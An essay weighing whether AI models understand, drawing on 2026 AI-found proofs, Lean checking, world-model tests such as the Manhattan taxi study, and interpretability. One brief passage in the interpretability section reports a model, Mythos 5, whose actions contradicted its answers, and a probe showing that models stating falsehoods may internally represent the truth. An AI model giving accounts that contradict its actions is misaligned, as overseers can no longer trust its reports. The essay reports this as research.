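Mappouras tried the idea on four models: GPT-4o, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4. All could say where the hands of a clock point at half past six. When he asked for a picture of such a clock, they mostly drew the hands near ten and two, as advertisements do. They could also describe a hexagon, but when he asked for a hexagonal stop sign, they drew the usual octagon. GPT-4o sometimes got the sign right after hints, then failed again in a new conversation.

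This is the same gap between describing a thing and producing it that Mancoridis and colleagues found with rhymes and haiku. The test sets a strangely low threshold for general intelligence, because a model that reliably drew the clock would meet the definition. The second rule is also hard to check, since Mappouras had to guess which pictures were rare in the training data. A company could defeat the test by adding more pictures of clocks to that data. Mappouras therefore suggested stricter versions, such as training a model only on music from before about 1800 and seeing whether it composes in a later style.

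Unsolved problems satisfy the second rule without any such effort, because no training data can contain a solution that nobody has found. They also suit the question of whether machines can go beyond imitation and produce new knowledge, as Mind Matters (2025) put it in reporting an interview with Mappouras.

### The results of 2026

The models that Mappouras tested could not do this, but models about a year later could. De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that in May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds more results.

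Three results followed within a month. One concerns quantum computers and another concerns prime numbers. The third settled the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every well-behaved transformation of a space with infinitely many dimensions maps some smaller part of that space into itself, as rotating a globe keeps its axis in place. An Anthropic model constructed a transformation for which no such part exists.

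| Result | Announced | Who found it | Written form | Who had followed the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | 6 November | A startup's research system running an Anthropic model | Paper and computer-checked proof | Four specialists, who wrote a guide to it |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude | 17 million lines of computer-checked proof | Nobody had read it through |
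| Invariant subspace problem | 2 December | An Anthropic model | Five-page paper and 3,753 lines of computer-checked proof | Anthropic's researchers and a mathematician who wrote a walkthrough |

Famous results might be a few lucky successes, so it helps to count how many problems have been solved. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four, so the annual rate was sixteen times higher than the record.

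The same count gives some evidence on whether AI makes its discoveries mainly by searching for counterexamples. A counterexample is a single object that disproves a general claim, and a machine might find one by trying huge numbers of objects, with no idea why the claim fails. If AI were mainly good at this, counterexamples would make up an unusually large share of its results. Among the top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of its results, compared with a quarter of what people had achieved over the past decade. Even the invariant subspace counterexample couldn't be found by a program running through a list, because the hard part is proving that the transformation leaves no smaller part in place.

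### One proof, from the run to the readers

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is the best documented of the three. Most of the known dramatic quantum speedups rely on a hidden pattern in the input, such as a repeating sequence. In the late 2000s Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether quantum computers could also be exponentially faster on random input, which almost never has a pattern. They measured speed by how many times a computer must look at the input.

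They turned this into a question about polynomials. After $T$ looks, the probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial in the bits of the input, with degree $d$ at most $2T$ and values between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives an example with four bits:

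$$f(x)=0.1+0.5x_4+0.2x_1x_2+0.1x_3$$

Flipping $x_4$ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of $x_3$ is 0.01. Flipping $x_1$ changes the value only when $x_2$ is 1, so its influence is 0.02, and the same goes for $x_2$.

An ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential of those that remain, and so on. In the example, reading $x_4$ alone cuts the variance of $f$, a measure of how much its value varies, from 0.0725 to 0.01. This would fail if a polynomial could vary a lot while spreading its variation thinly over millions of bits. The conjecture rules that out. If $v$ is the variance, some bit has an influence of at least

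$$c\left(\frac{v}{d}\right)^{k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are fixed positive numbers, however many bits there are. A quantum computer therefore can't be exponentially faster at answering yes-or-no questions about most random inputs.

PSI (Physical Superintelligence), a startup, ran a non-public Anthropic model inside its own research system, which had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own language, accepted it. PSI then set the system to work on related problems, and it improved the result twice while doing so. The proof builds on published ideas by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. PSI's announcement doesn't describe the system's starting instructions. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he doesn't know how much the research system contributed and how much the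 model did, so the credit is as hard to divide here as it was in Battleship.

Four specialists who had proved a special case in August then studied the proof. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) present it in four main steps, connect each to earlier work and accept weaker numerical results to make the ideas clearer. They told PSI that the proof extends several lines of research and combines them "in a rather magical way".

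Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes its formal statement, so somebody has to check that the statement is the one mathematicians meant. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) did this and reran the proof through three separate checking programs. As a control, the auditors deleted one condition, which makes the statement false, and confirmed that the proof no longer passed.

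The Aaronson-Ambainis proof meets most of Mappouras's conditions. Researchers had sought it for some seventeen years, so the model can't have known it already. The published ideas it needed were presumably in the model's training data. It is less clear that the proof meets the rule against outside help, since Lean shows where a proof goes wrong as well as whether it is right. Mappouras also requires the new knowledge to become a lasting part of the system. A language model loses a discovery when the run ends unless somebody stores its notes or retrains it, so the system passes only if the stored files count as part of it. The Riemann case is a worse fit, because a mathematician worked with Claude throughout.

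### Whether a search could have found the proofs

Leyton-Brown and Shoham give settling whether P = NP as an example of a single achievement that would be enough evidence of understanding. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that the problem was still publicly unsolved in late November.

AI has come close, though. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, which researchers have regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The theorem concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. Computers can work out the determinant of a large table quickly, but the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster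 than any fixed power of the table's size.

A day later OpenAI proved that no method can multiply two $n$-by-$n$ matrices in fewer than about $n^{2.25}$ steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, says he had never expected a result of this type to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Both theorems cover every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of, so testing methods one by one could never prove them.

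A sceptic can reply that a program could search for the proofs instead. Lean can check whether a proof is correct without knowing what it is about, much as Searle's man handles Chinese without understanding it. A program that generated every possible text, shortest first, and passed each one to Lean would eventually prove every theorem that has a proof, but nobody would say that either program understands mathematics.

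The pair would take far too long, for the same reason that Block's table is too big to build. Suppose each of the 3,753 lines in the invariant subspace proof had only ten plausible options. A blind search would face $10^{3753}$ candidate proofs. If the searcher could find out after each line whether it was on the right track, 37,530 attempts would be enough. But Lean can only confirm that a step is legal, not that it brings the proof closer to completion. A successful search therefore needs the model to have good judgement about which legal steps are promising.

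The low cost of the results is also evidence against blind search. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the computation needed to find ten new results in the summer of 2026 would have cost roughly $2,000 in total. But Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, pointed out that there was no news of how many problems the model had tried without success.

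Failed attempts also matter because a checker can hide them. A proof checker picks the correct proof out of a model's suggestions, as the Battleship add-on picked the good question. If a mathematician sent colleagues a thousand proofs of P ≠ NP and 999 were nonsense, the colleagues would doubt that the author understood the correct one. With Lean as a filter, nobody has to see the other 999. A rule that counts only the best result therefore drops Leyton-Brown and Shoham's limit on ridiculous answers. The discarded attempts would show whether the model's failures were near misses or nonsense. Near misses seem more likely, since random guessing would not produce a correct proof even in a billion tries.

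The remaining explanation is a search guided by learned judgement, which is also how AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players in 2016. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the Riemann proof to AlphaGo's Move 37, which astonished professional players. Someone who denies that AlphaGo understood Go can also deny that the new proofs show understanding. The comparison is imperfect, because AlphaGo could only play Go, while Anthropic's models have found proofs about prime numbers, quantum computers and infinite spaces. Their mathematical judgement must be general enough to carry over between distant subjects. Epoch AI's finding that models reuse existing ideas in its research tasks suggests that this judgement doesn't extend equally to everything.

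### Proofs that people don't understand

De Toffoli and Duede explain that a proof used to be good evidence of understanding because, for most of history, anyone who proved a new theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true. In the terms of the potemkin research, proving a theorem was a keystone for people. It may not be one for models, because a formal proof can be correct and checkable without being intelligible.

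The Riemann proof is an extreme case. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians checked its 17 million lines with several programs within a day. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Levent Alpöge, who found the proof with Claude, first said that a written version would run to over 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was 60,000 pages, most of them probably unnecessary.

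Buzzard's remark is about people, and it doesn't settle whether Claude knows why the theorem is true. A system may produce an unreadable proof because it has only a long chain of valid steps, or because nobody asked it to be brief. Not all AI proofs are opaque, either. Blanc and colleagues' guide to the Aaronson-Ambainis proof is dated the day after PSI announced the result, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea published his walkthrough of the invariant subspace counterexample within days. Aaronson hadn't yet understood the proof of his own conjecture, but he trusted it because Lean had accepted it and other experts had followed it.

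The mathematician Terence Tao argued in a lecture last summer that his profession should reward people less for finding a proof first and more for digesting it. In his phrase, quoted by McBurnett, the aim is a result "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Digesting a proof would also be a good test for a model. The examiner could ask which few ideas the argument depends on, what would fail if one assumption were dropped, and where else the method works, much as Turing's examiner asked about a winter's day. Lean only checks that a proof is correct, so good answers would show more than a certificate does. A little evidence of this kind already exists. PSI's system improved its own result, and Blanc and colleagues used Anthropic's public models while working to understand the proof.

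Lovelace's objection still has some force when it comes to choosing problems. People posed all the famous conjectures that AI settled in 2026. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman argues that choosing what to work on will remain a human job, because a machine can help to explore questions but can't decide what matters to us. He is right about what matters to people, but that doesn't show that a machine can't pose a question they would care about. An examiner could test this by mixing a model's conjectures with human ones, hiding who wrote them, and seeing which ones mathematicians choose to work on.

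## What understanding could mean beyond capability

When Buzzard complained that nobody knows why the Riemann hypothesis is true, he wanted something that a correct proof hadn't given him, and most people would call it understanding. But people use the same word for other things too. A teacher who says that a pupil doesn't understand multiplication might mean any of these:

- **Proper use:** The pupil can't use the table everywhere it applies, for rows of chairs as well as for "seven eights".
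- **A working model:** The pupil has no picture of how rows, seats and totals hang together, and can't say what would happen to the total if somebody took away a row.
- **Human-like processes:** The pupil gets the answers by a method quite unlike the one people use.
- **Conscious grasp:** The pupil has never had the experience of seeing that seven rows of eight have to make fifty-six.

Chen, Grimm and colleagues show how such meanings can lead to different judgements, using two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores measurements for one second, two seconds and so on. EQUATION calculates $d=\tfrac12 g t^2$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $t$ the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION gets only 76% of the questions on a test right, while LOOK-UP gets 83%. Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling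 objects better. Dr Decode, who cares how the programs work, prefers EQUATION. They agree on every fact about the programs, but Dr Benchmark thinks that understanding consists of doing well on the test, while Dr Decode thinks that the score is only evidence of something inside the program.

Dr Benchmark might still change sides without looking inside either program. LOOK-UP has no entry for a fall of 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, which is nearly right for a heavy object.

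Potts and colleagues, who argued against behavioural tests in 2021, distinguished three stances on where to look for understanding: in a system's behaviour, in its internal workings, or in how its words and internal objects connect to things in the world. The choice matters even when comparing LOOK-UP and EQUATION on falling objects. LOOK-UP does better on the test, but EQUATION contains the law, while LOOK-UP contains only a list. However, if LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they link it very directly to actual falling objects, whereas whoever wrote EQUATION may have copied the formula from a book.

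### The case that behaviour is enough

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does, based on how it behaves. They wrote about general intelligence, but the argument also works for understanding. We judge whether a colleague understands something without looking inside her head, by listening to her and watching her solve problems as the evidence builds up. Nobody is good at everything or free of mistakes, so it would be unfair to demand either of a machine.

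They sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Johnson, who wrote about the article for the university. The lowest is roughly the level of the Turing test and includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people make. They judged that the leading models had reached the lower two tiers, which is more than we require of a person before we consider them generally intelligent. AI's mathematical results later in 2026 have made the top tier look reachable too.

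The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He began with Block's lookup table, which refutes a behavioural definition of intelligence but leaves open whether actual machines are intelligent. He added that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good output without being bigger than the universe, as the table would have to be, and cited language models as proof. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show.

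Maudlin's better argument is about evidence. In a grocery shop, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If we learned that many people had spent years making imitation fruit, and that some of it might be on the shelf, a glance would no longer be enough, even though the apples looked the same. Similarly, learning where a system came from can give us more reason to think it could pass a test without understanding, which makes a pass weaker evidence. Maudlin is right that this isn't prejudice. But a pass is still some evidence, and examiners can recover some of its strength by setting tasks that the builders couldn't have prepared for, such as proving a conjecture that had been open for decades.

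Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, denied that the two cases are alike. He argued that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas engineers built language models to predict text, and this mechanism explains the models' behaviour without any appeal to understanding. To establish general intelligence, he wrote, someone would have to show that the known mechanism can't fully account for what the system does.

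No physical system could meet that condition. If neuroscientists one day explained every human action in terms of nerve cells, people would fail it too, and we wouldn't conclude that they had never understood anything. Similarly, a complete account of an adding machine's gears doesn't show that the machine isn't adding. The mechanism is also less well known than Vannacci suggests. Engineers trained the models to predict, but that leaves open what methods the models learned for doing so. Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego researchers, says of the models, "we do not understand why we were successful".

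Other critics accept a behavioural standard but deny that models meet it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, say that general intelligence has always meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They discounted AI's mathematical results as isolated and sometimes obscure. That was reasonable early in 2026, but the famous conjectures AI settled later that year were neither isolated nor obscure. Their criticism of the models' reliability has held up better, as the results of Humanity's First Exam show.

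Behavioural tests measure proper use more directly than the other meanings of understanding, because proper use consists of behaviour. Disagreements about it are mostly about which tasks should count. The San Diego researchers had trouble with this. They started from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then said that requiring a body was human-centred bias. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, pointed out that their definition was already human-centred.

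### Whether text alone can give meaning

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on form, the words themselves, cannot learn what those words mean. In their view, meaning connects a sentence to what its speaker wants to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at noticing which words follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering as one of the speakers. Small talk goes well. When the other speaker describes a catapult for throwing coconuts, the octopus can reply that it sounds like a great idea. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks.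 The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

As a forecast, the octopus story hasn't held up, since today's language models give sensible advice about bears. The octopus heard only two people chatting, while the models have read an enormous amount about bears, sticks and weapons. But Bender and Koller's claim doesn't depend on the forecast. A defender can still say that the model's good advice is meaningful only to the person who reads it.

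The usual reply appeals to how people's words get their meaning. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, but his name refers to him when we use it because we learned it from people who learned it from others, in a chain that goes back to people who knew him. Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe the argument that language models belong to the same chain, because they learned from text that people wrote. Opponents answer that the chain carries meaning only to those who also have senses and intentions of their own. That answer is harder to apply to the newest models, which also train on images and learn from the results of their actions, so they aren't trained only on form in Bender and Koller's sense.

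Learning from text does seem to have left particular gaps. In a test that psychologists use with children, a person finds a bag labelled "chocolate" but full of popcorn, and the child has to say what the person believes is inside. Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original test, often still answered that the person expected chocolate. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a later analysis that traced many such errors to missing knowledge about the world, such as that people can see into a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared when the researchers stated this knowledge explicitly. So the models had lacked knowledge that children get from seeing, but a sentence of text could supply it.

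Behavioural tests can find gaps like that one, but they can't test a system's link to the world. Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has come to know a patient, Alex, over many conversations. Another woman, Alex B, is so similar that conversations with her would have left the therapist in exactly the same state, but the therapist has never met her. Many people would say that the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B. Asking the therapist questions could not reveal this difference, because it lies entirely in the past.

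### Testing for a coherent picture

In a well-known experiment, a network learned the board game Othello only from lists of legal moves. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, which suggests that it had formed a representation of the board. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* warns against extending this result to ordinary language. The moves of an Othello game determine the whole board, but nobody has shown that verbal descriptions determine the physical world in the same way.

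The San Diego researchers' minimal criterion for a world model is that a system can say what would happen if circumstances were different. A behavioural test can check that. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, did so with taxi rides in Manhattan, whose true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street between them.

They took the start and end points of real rides and wrote a route for each as a list of directions, such as "east, north, north". The routes were shortest paths, shortest paths after randomly altering street lengths to imitate traffic, or random wanders. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next direction. The models' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and the models usually found the shortest route between two places.

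Legal turns are poor evidence of a map, as Vafa and colleagues show with a version of Connect Four. Players drop disks into seven columns, and a move is legal as long as the column isn't full. If the columns are 1,000 disks deep, a program that picks a column at random without tracking the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

An old theorem about such systems provides a better test. Any two different situations can be told apart by some sequence of moves that is legal in one and illegal in the other, but the sequence may be long. Suppose the third column has room for two more disks on one board and for five on another. Both boards allow the next disk in that column and the one after it, and only the third disk reveals the difference. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations, in two ways:

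- **Compression:** Two journeys end at the same corner, so the same onward routes are legal after both. The model makes a mistake if it accepts a route after one journey and rejects it after the other.
- **Distinction:** Two journeys end at different corners. The model should accept some onward routes only after the first journey. The researchers measured how many of the true differences it found, and how many of the differences it drew were true.

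The compression test compares pairs of routes that end at the same corner, so any difference the model draws between them is false. The score is the share of pairs for which the model draws no difference. One model scored 100% when only differences in the next turn counted, but 50% when differences over longer sequences of turns also counted, because it treated one corner as two places in half the pairs.

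Vafa and colleagues also worked out what map each model's answers implied. The maps looked little like Manhattan, with streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers passing above other streets. The models' route-finding broke down when the researchers forced them to take detours.

These models learned only from lists of directions, so the results don't show how well a general language model knows Manhattan. The tests compare a model with the true map, which a good taxi driver's mental map might not match perfectly either. But a driver who meets a closed street can usually find another way round, and these models couldn't, which is the practical reason to care whether a map is coherent.

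A theorem explains why forcing detours is useful. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel proved that any agent able to generalise across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings. They also showed how to extract that model from the agent's choices, and that better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate one. The taxi models could do without a good map only because they had not yet faced demanding tasks. Broad enough success is therefore evidence of a working model, much as Levesque argued for addition.

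This approach has two limits. Vafa and colleagues could mark the answers because they had the true map, and nobody has an equivalent for grief or the economy. A model that predicts well may also fall short of what Buzzard wanted. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that AI systems often do understand, in the sense that they contain an adequate model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable prediction. But he thinks their understanding is "fractured" because it only weakly unifies what they know and doesn't explicitly reduce complicated facts to simpler ones the way a scientific theory does.

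### Processes like ours, and other kinds of understanding

Maudlin holds that we call other people intelligent because we have good reason to think they are doing something similar to what we do when we think. Similar output alone isn't enough. In the 1960s, for example, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but this doesn't show that they could reason about people.

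Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a comparison of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. People and models often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even if the material included an explicit statement that the facts were uncertain.

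The results agreed on ordinary sources, but the uncertain cases exposed a difference in process. A behavioural test can therefore show that two processes differ, but it cannot establish that they are the same, because different methods might agree in every case anyone has tried.

It is also unclear why the processes should have to match. Block allowed that Martians could be intelligent, and the San Diego researchers describe an alien known only by radio, which we would call intelligent before learning anything about its biology. Maudlin would accept the alien because it presumably evolved somewhat as we did. Evolutionary history seems a strange thing for understanding to depend on. If we learned that engineers had built the alien, we would have a reason to look for tricks, but that would not change anything it had said.

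In a 2023 survey of the debate over whether language models understand, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggested that there may be distinct modes of understanding, each with strengths and limitations, and that researchers should study them and how to combine them. Keller and Eisenmann go further and blame much of the dispute on treating thought as all or nothing. On that view, any task that people manage and models fail is proof that the models lack the ability altogether. But people's abilities vary too, and we don't conclude that a six-year-old has no idea what others believe just because an adult does better.

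Their examples come from tests of inferring what other people believe, like the one with the bag of popcorn. On forty stories that a research assistant wrote from scratch, GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds. On another new set of tasks, it scored about ten percentage points below people. These results are more useful than a yes or no, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, so we can't tell from them how current models would do.

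If understanding comes in modes and degrees, any failure can be explained away as a model understanding in its own way, and then no result could count against its understanding. Keller and Eisenmann don't say what result would. The idea is useful when somebody states in advance which tasks a mode should make easy and which it should make hard. One such claim is that models learn about the world from text, so they will miss what is obvious to anyone with eyes. The transparent bag test supports this claim.

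Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, recommends separating functional understanding from human-like understanding and describing models by the tasks they can do reliably. He thinks fluent writing shouldn't count as evidence of beliefs or desires. This is sound advice for anyone choosing a system, but people who ask whether a model really understands usually want to know more than which tasks it can do.

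### Conscious grasp

Chen, Grimm and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The daughter can use the word properly, and may be able to predict how people in love behave, but she hasn't felt it. Similarly, you can know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still learn something when you see them represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn.

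The best argument for requiring experience is that we can't find anything else missing in such cases, and the best reply is that something else probably is missing. After seeing the peppercorn, for example, you can estimate how large the Earth would look from near the Sun, which you perhaps couldn't do before. Chen, Grimm and colleagues suggest that people may acquire an internal model of love through experience, while the understanding consists of the model. If so, a machine might acquire the same model in another way. People also often feel sure that they understand something and turn out to be wrong, so understanding must involve more than the feeling. Some philosophers, including Henk de Regt, have accounts of understanding that don't depend on subjective awareness. According to the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, he and his colleagues are exploring a benchmark that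 would measure degrees of understanding in people and machines.

Behavioural tests cannot show conscious understanding, at least in language models. We normally find out about other people's experience by asking them. But a model trained on human writing has read millions of descriptions of suddenly seeing the point, so it is about equally likely to give a convincing one whether or not it has had the experience. Its report is therefore not evidence of experience. Examining the model's internals doesn't help yet either, because there is no widely accepted account of experience or of how to measure it.

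### What looking inside can add

For the other meanings, evidence from inside a model can show how it will handle questions that nobody has asked. Anyone who reads LOOK-UP's code can see that it will fail at 2.5 seconds and at every other time that isn't in the table. Testing its answers would have shown this only for the times somebody asked about.

Researchers can't read a language model's code in this way, because what it has learned is spread over billions of numbers. They have two main substitutes. One is the probe, a simple program that learns to detect some fact from the network's internal activity. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that detected whether Llama-3-8B, a small model, was processing a true or a false statement, with 94% accuracy on clear-cut cases. A model that says something false may therefore have represented the truth internally. This would be worth knowing about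 a model such as Mythos 5, whose actions contradicted its answers.

The other substitute is to trace which internal features lead to which others. Researchers who did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku found two processes that don't look like recalling a stored sentence. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first arrived at Texas and then went from Texas to Austin. When writing verse, it picked candidate rhymes for a line before it began to write the line.

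A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Chen, Grimm and colleagues draw a comparison with a student whose brain turns out to encode Newton's law of gravity, but who keeps misapplying it. We would hesitate to say that the student understands the law. To check whether a model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene on its internal state. If replacing the representation of Texas with that of California makes the model answer "Sacramento", the representation helped produce the answer. This applies Pfungst's method to the inside of the system, and it still relies on observing behaviour.

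The tracing works only for some prompts, because many internal features don't correspond to anything a person can name. One attempt used GPT-4 to label the artificial neurons of GPT-2, an early model. GPT-4 produced good explanations for just over a thousand neurons, but its explanations failed for the vast majority. A researcher who finds no map inside a model may therefore have looked in the wrong place.

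Even if better tools removed these obstacles, people could still disagree about what counts as understanding. Suppose researchers could show every step a model takes to answer questions about falling objects, including its use of the formula. Dr Decode would be satisfied. Someone who cares about links to the world would want to know where the formula came from, and someone who cares about conscious grasp would say that the steps don't show whether the model has it.

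### When two systems pass the same tests

Suppose two systems behave alike on every test anyone can run, and someone claims that only one of them understands. What does this claim predict?

On one view, to say that a system lacks understanding is to predict that it will fail in conditions nobody has tested yet. LOOK-UP and EQUATION might have had the same record before anyone asked about 2.5 seconds, but a person who knew which one only had a list could have predicted the result. The taxi models looked excellent until their routes included detours. Tests are finite and new conditions keep arising, so a difference could nearly always show up later. On this view, a claim about understanding should be a specific forecast. "The model doesn't understand Manhattan" is of little use without a prediction such as "it will get lost if we close Broadway".

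Anyone who expected every language model to fail on scrambled alphabets was wrong about GPT-5.4, and the bear turned out not to be a problem either. The San Diego researchers complain about sceptics who respond to each success by predicting failure just beyond it. Sceptics may make new predictions, but each one that fails should lower our confidence in the theory behind it. Likewise, each new kind of failure should trouble those who think that models already understand.

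The other view is that the difference predicts nothing. If the two systems would behave alike in every possible condition, including those nobody will ever test, then knowing which one understands doesn't help predict what either will do. A pragmatist such as Peirce would conclude that there is no real difference between them. Others reply that a difference can be real without predicting anything. Whether the therapist has met Alex is a fact, even though her sessions would go the same way either way. And if one of two systems that behave identically were conscious, that would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to switch it off.

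The two views disagree less than it seems, because they are about different cases. We can't tell from the outside which case we are in, since two systems that have behaved the same way so far might later diverge or might never do so. Evidence about their internal workings can help, because two systems shown to use the same method are unlikely to diverge on anything the method covers. But systems that use different methods won't necessarily diverge. Karatsuba's multiplication algorithm always gives the same product as the school method, and the difference in method affects only how long the calculation takes.
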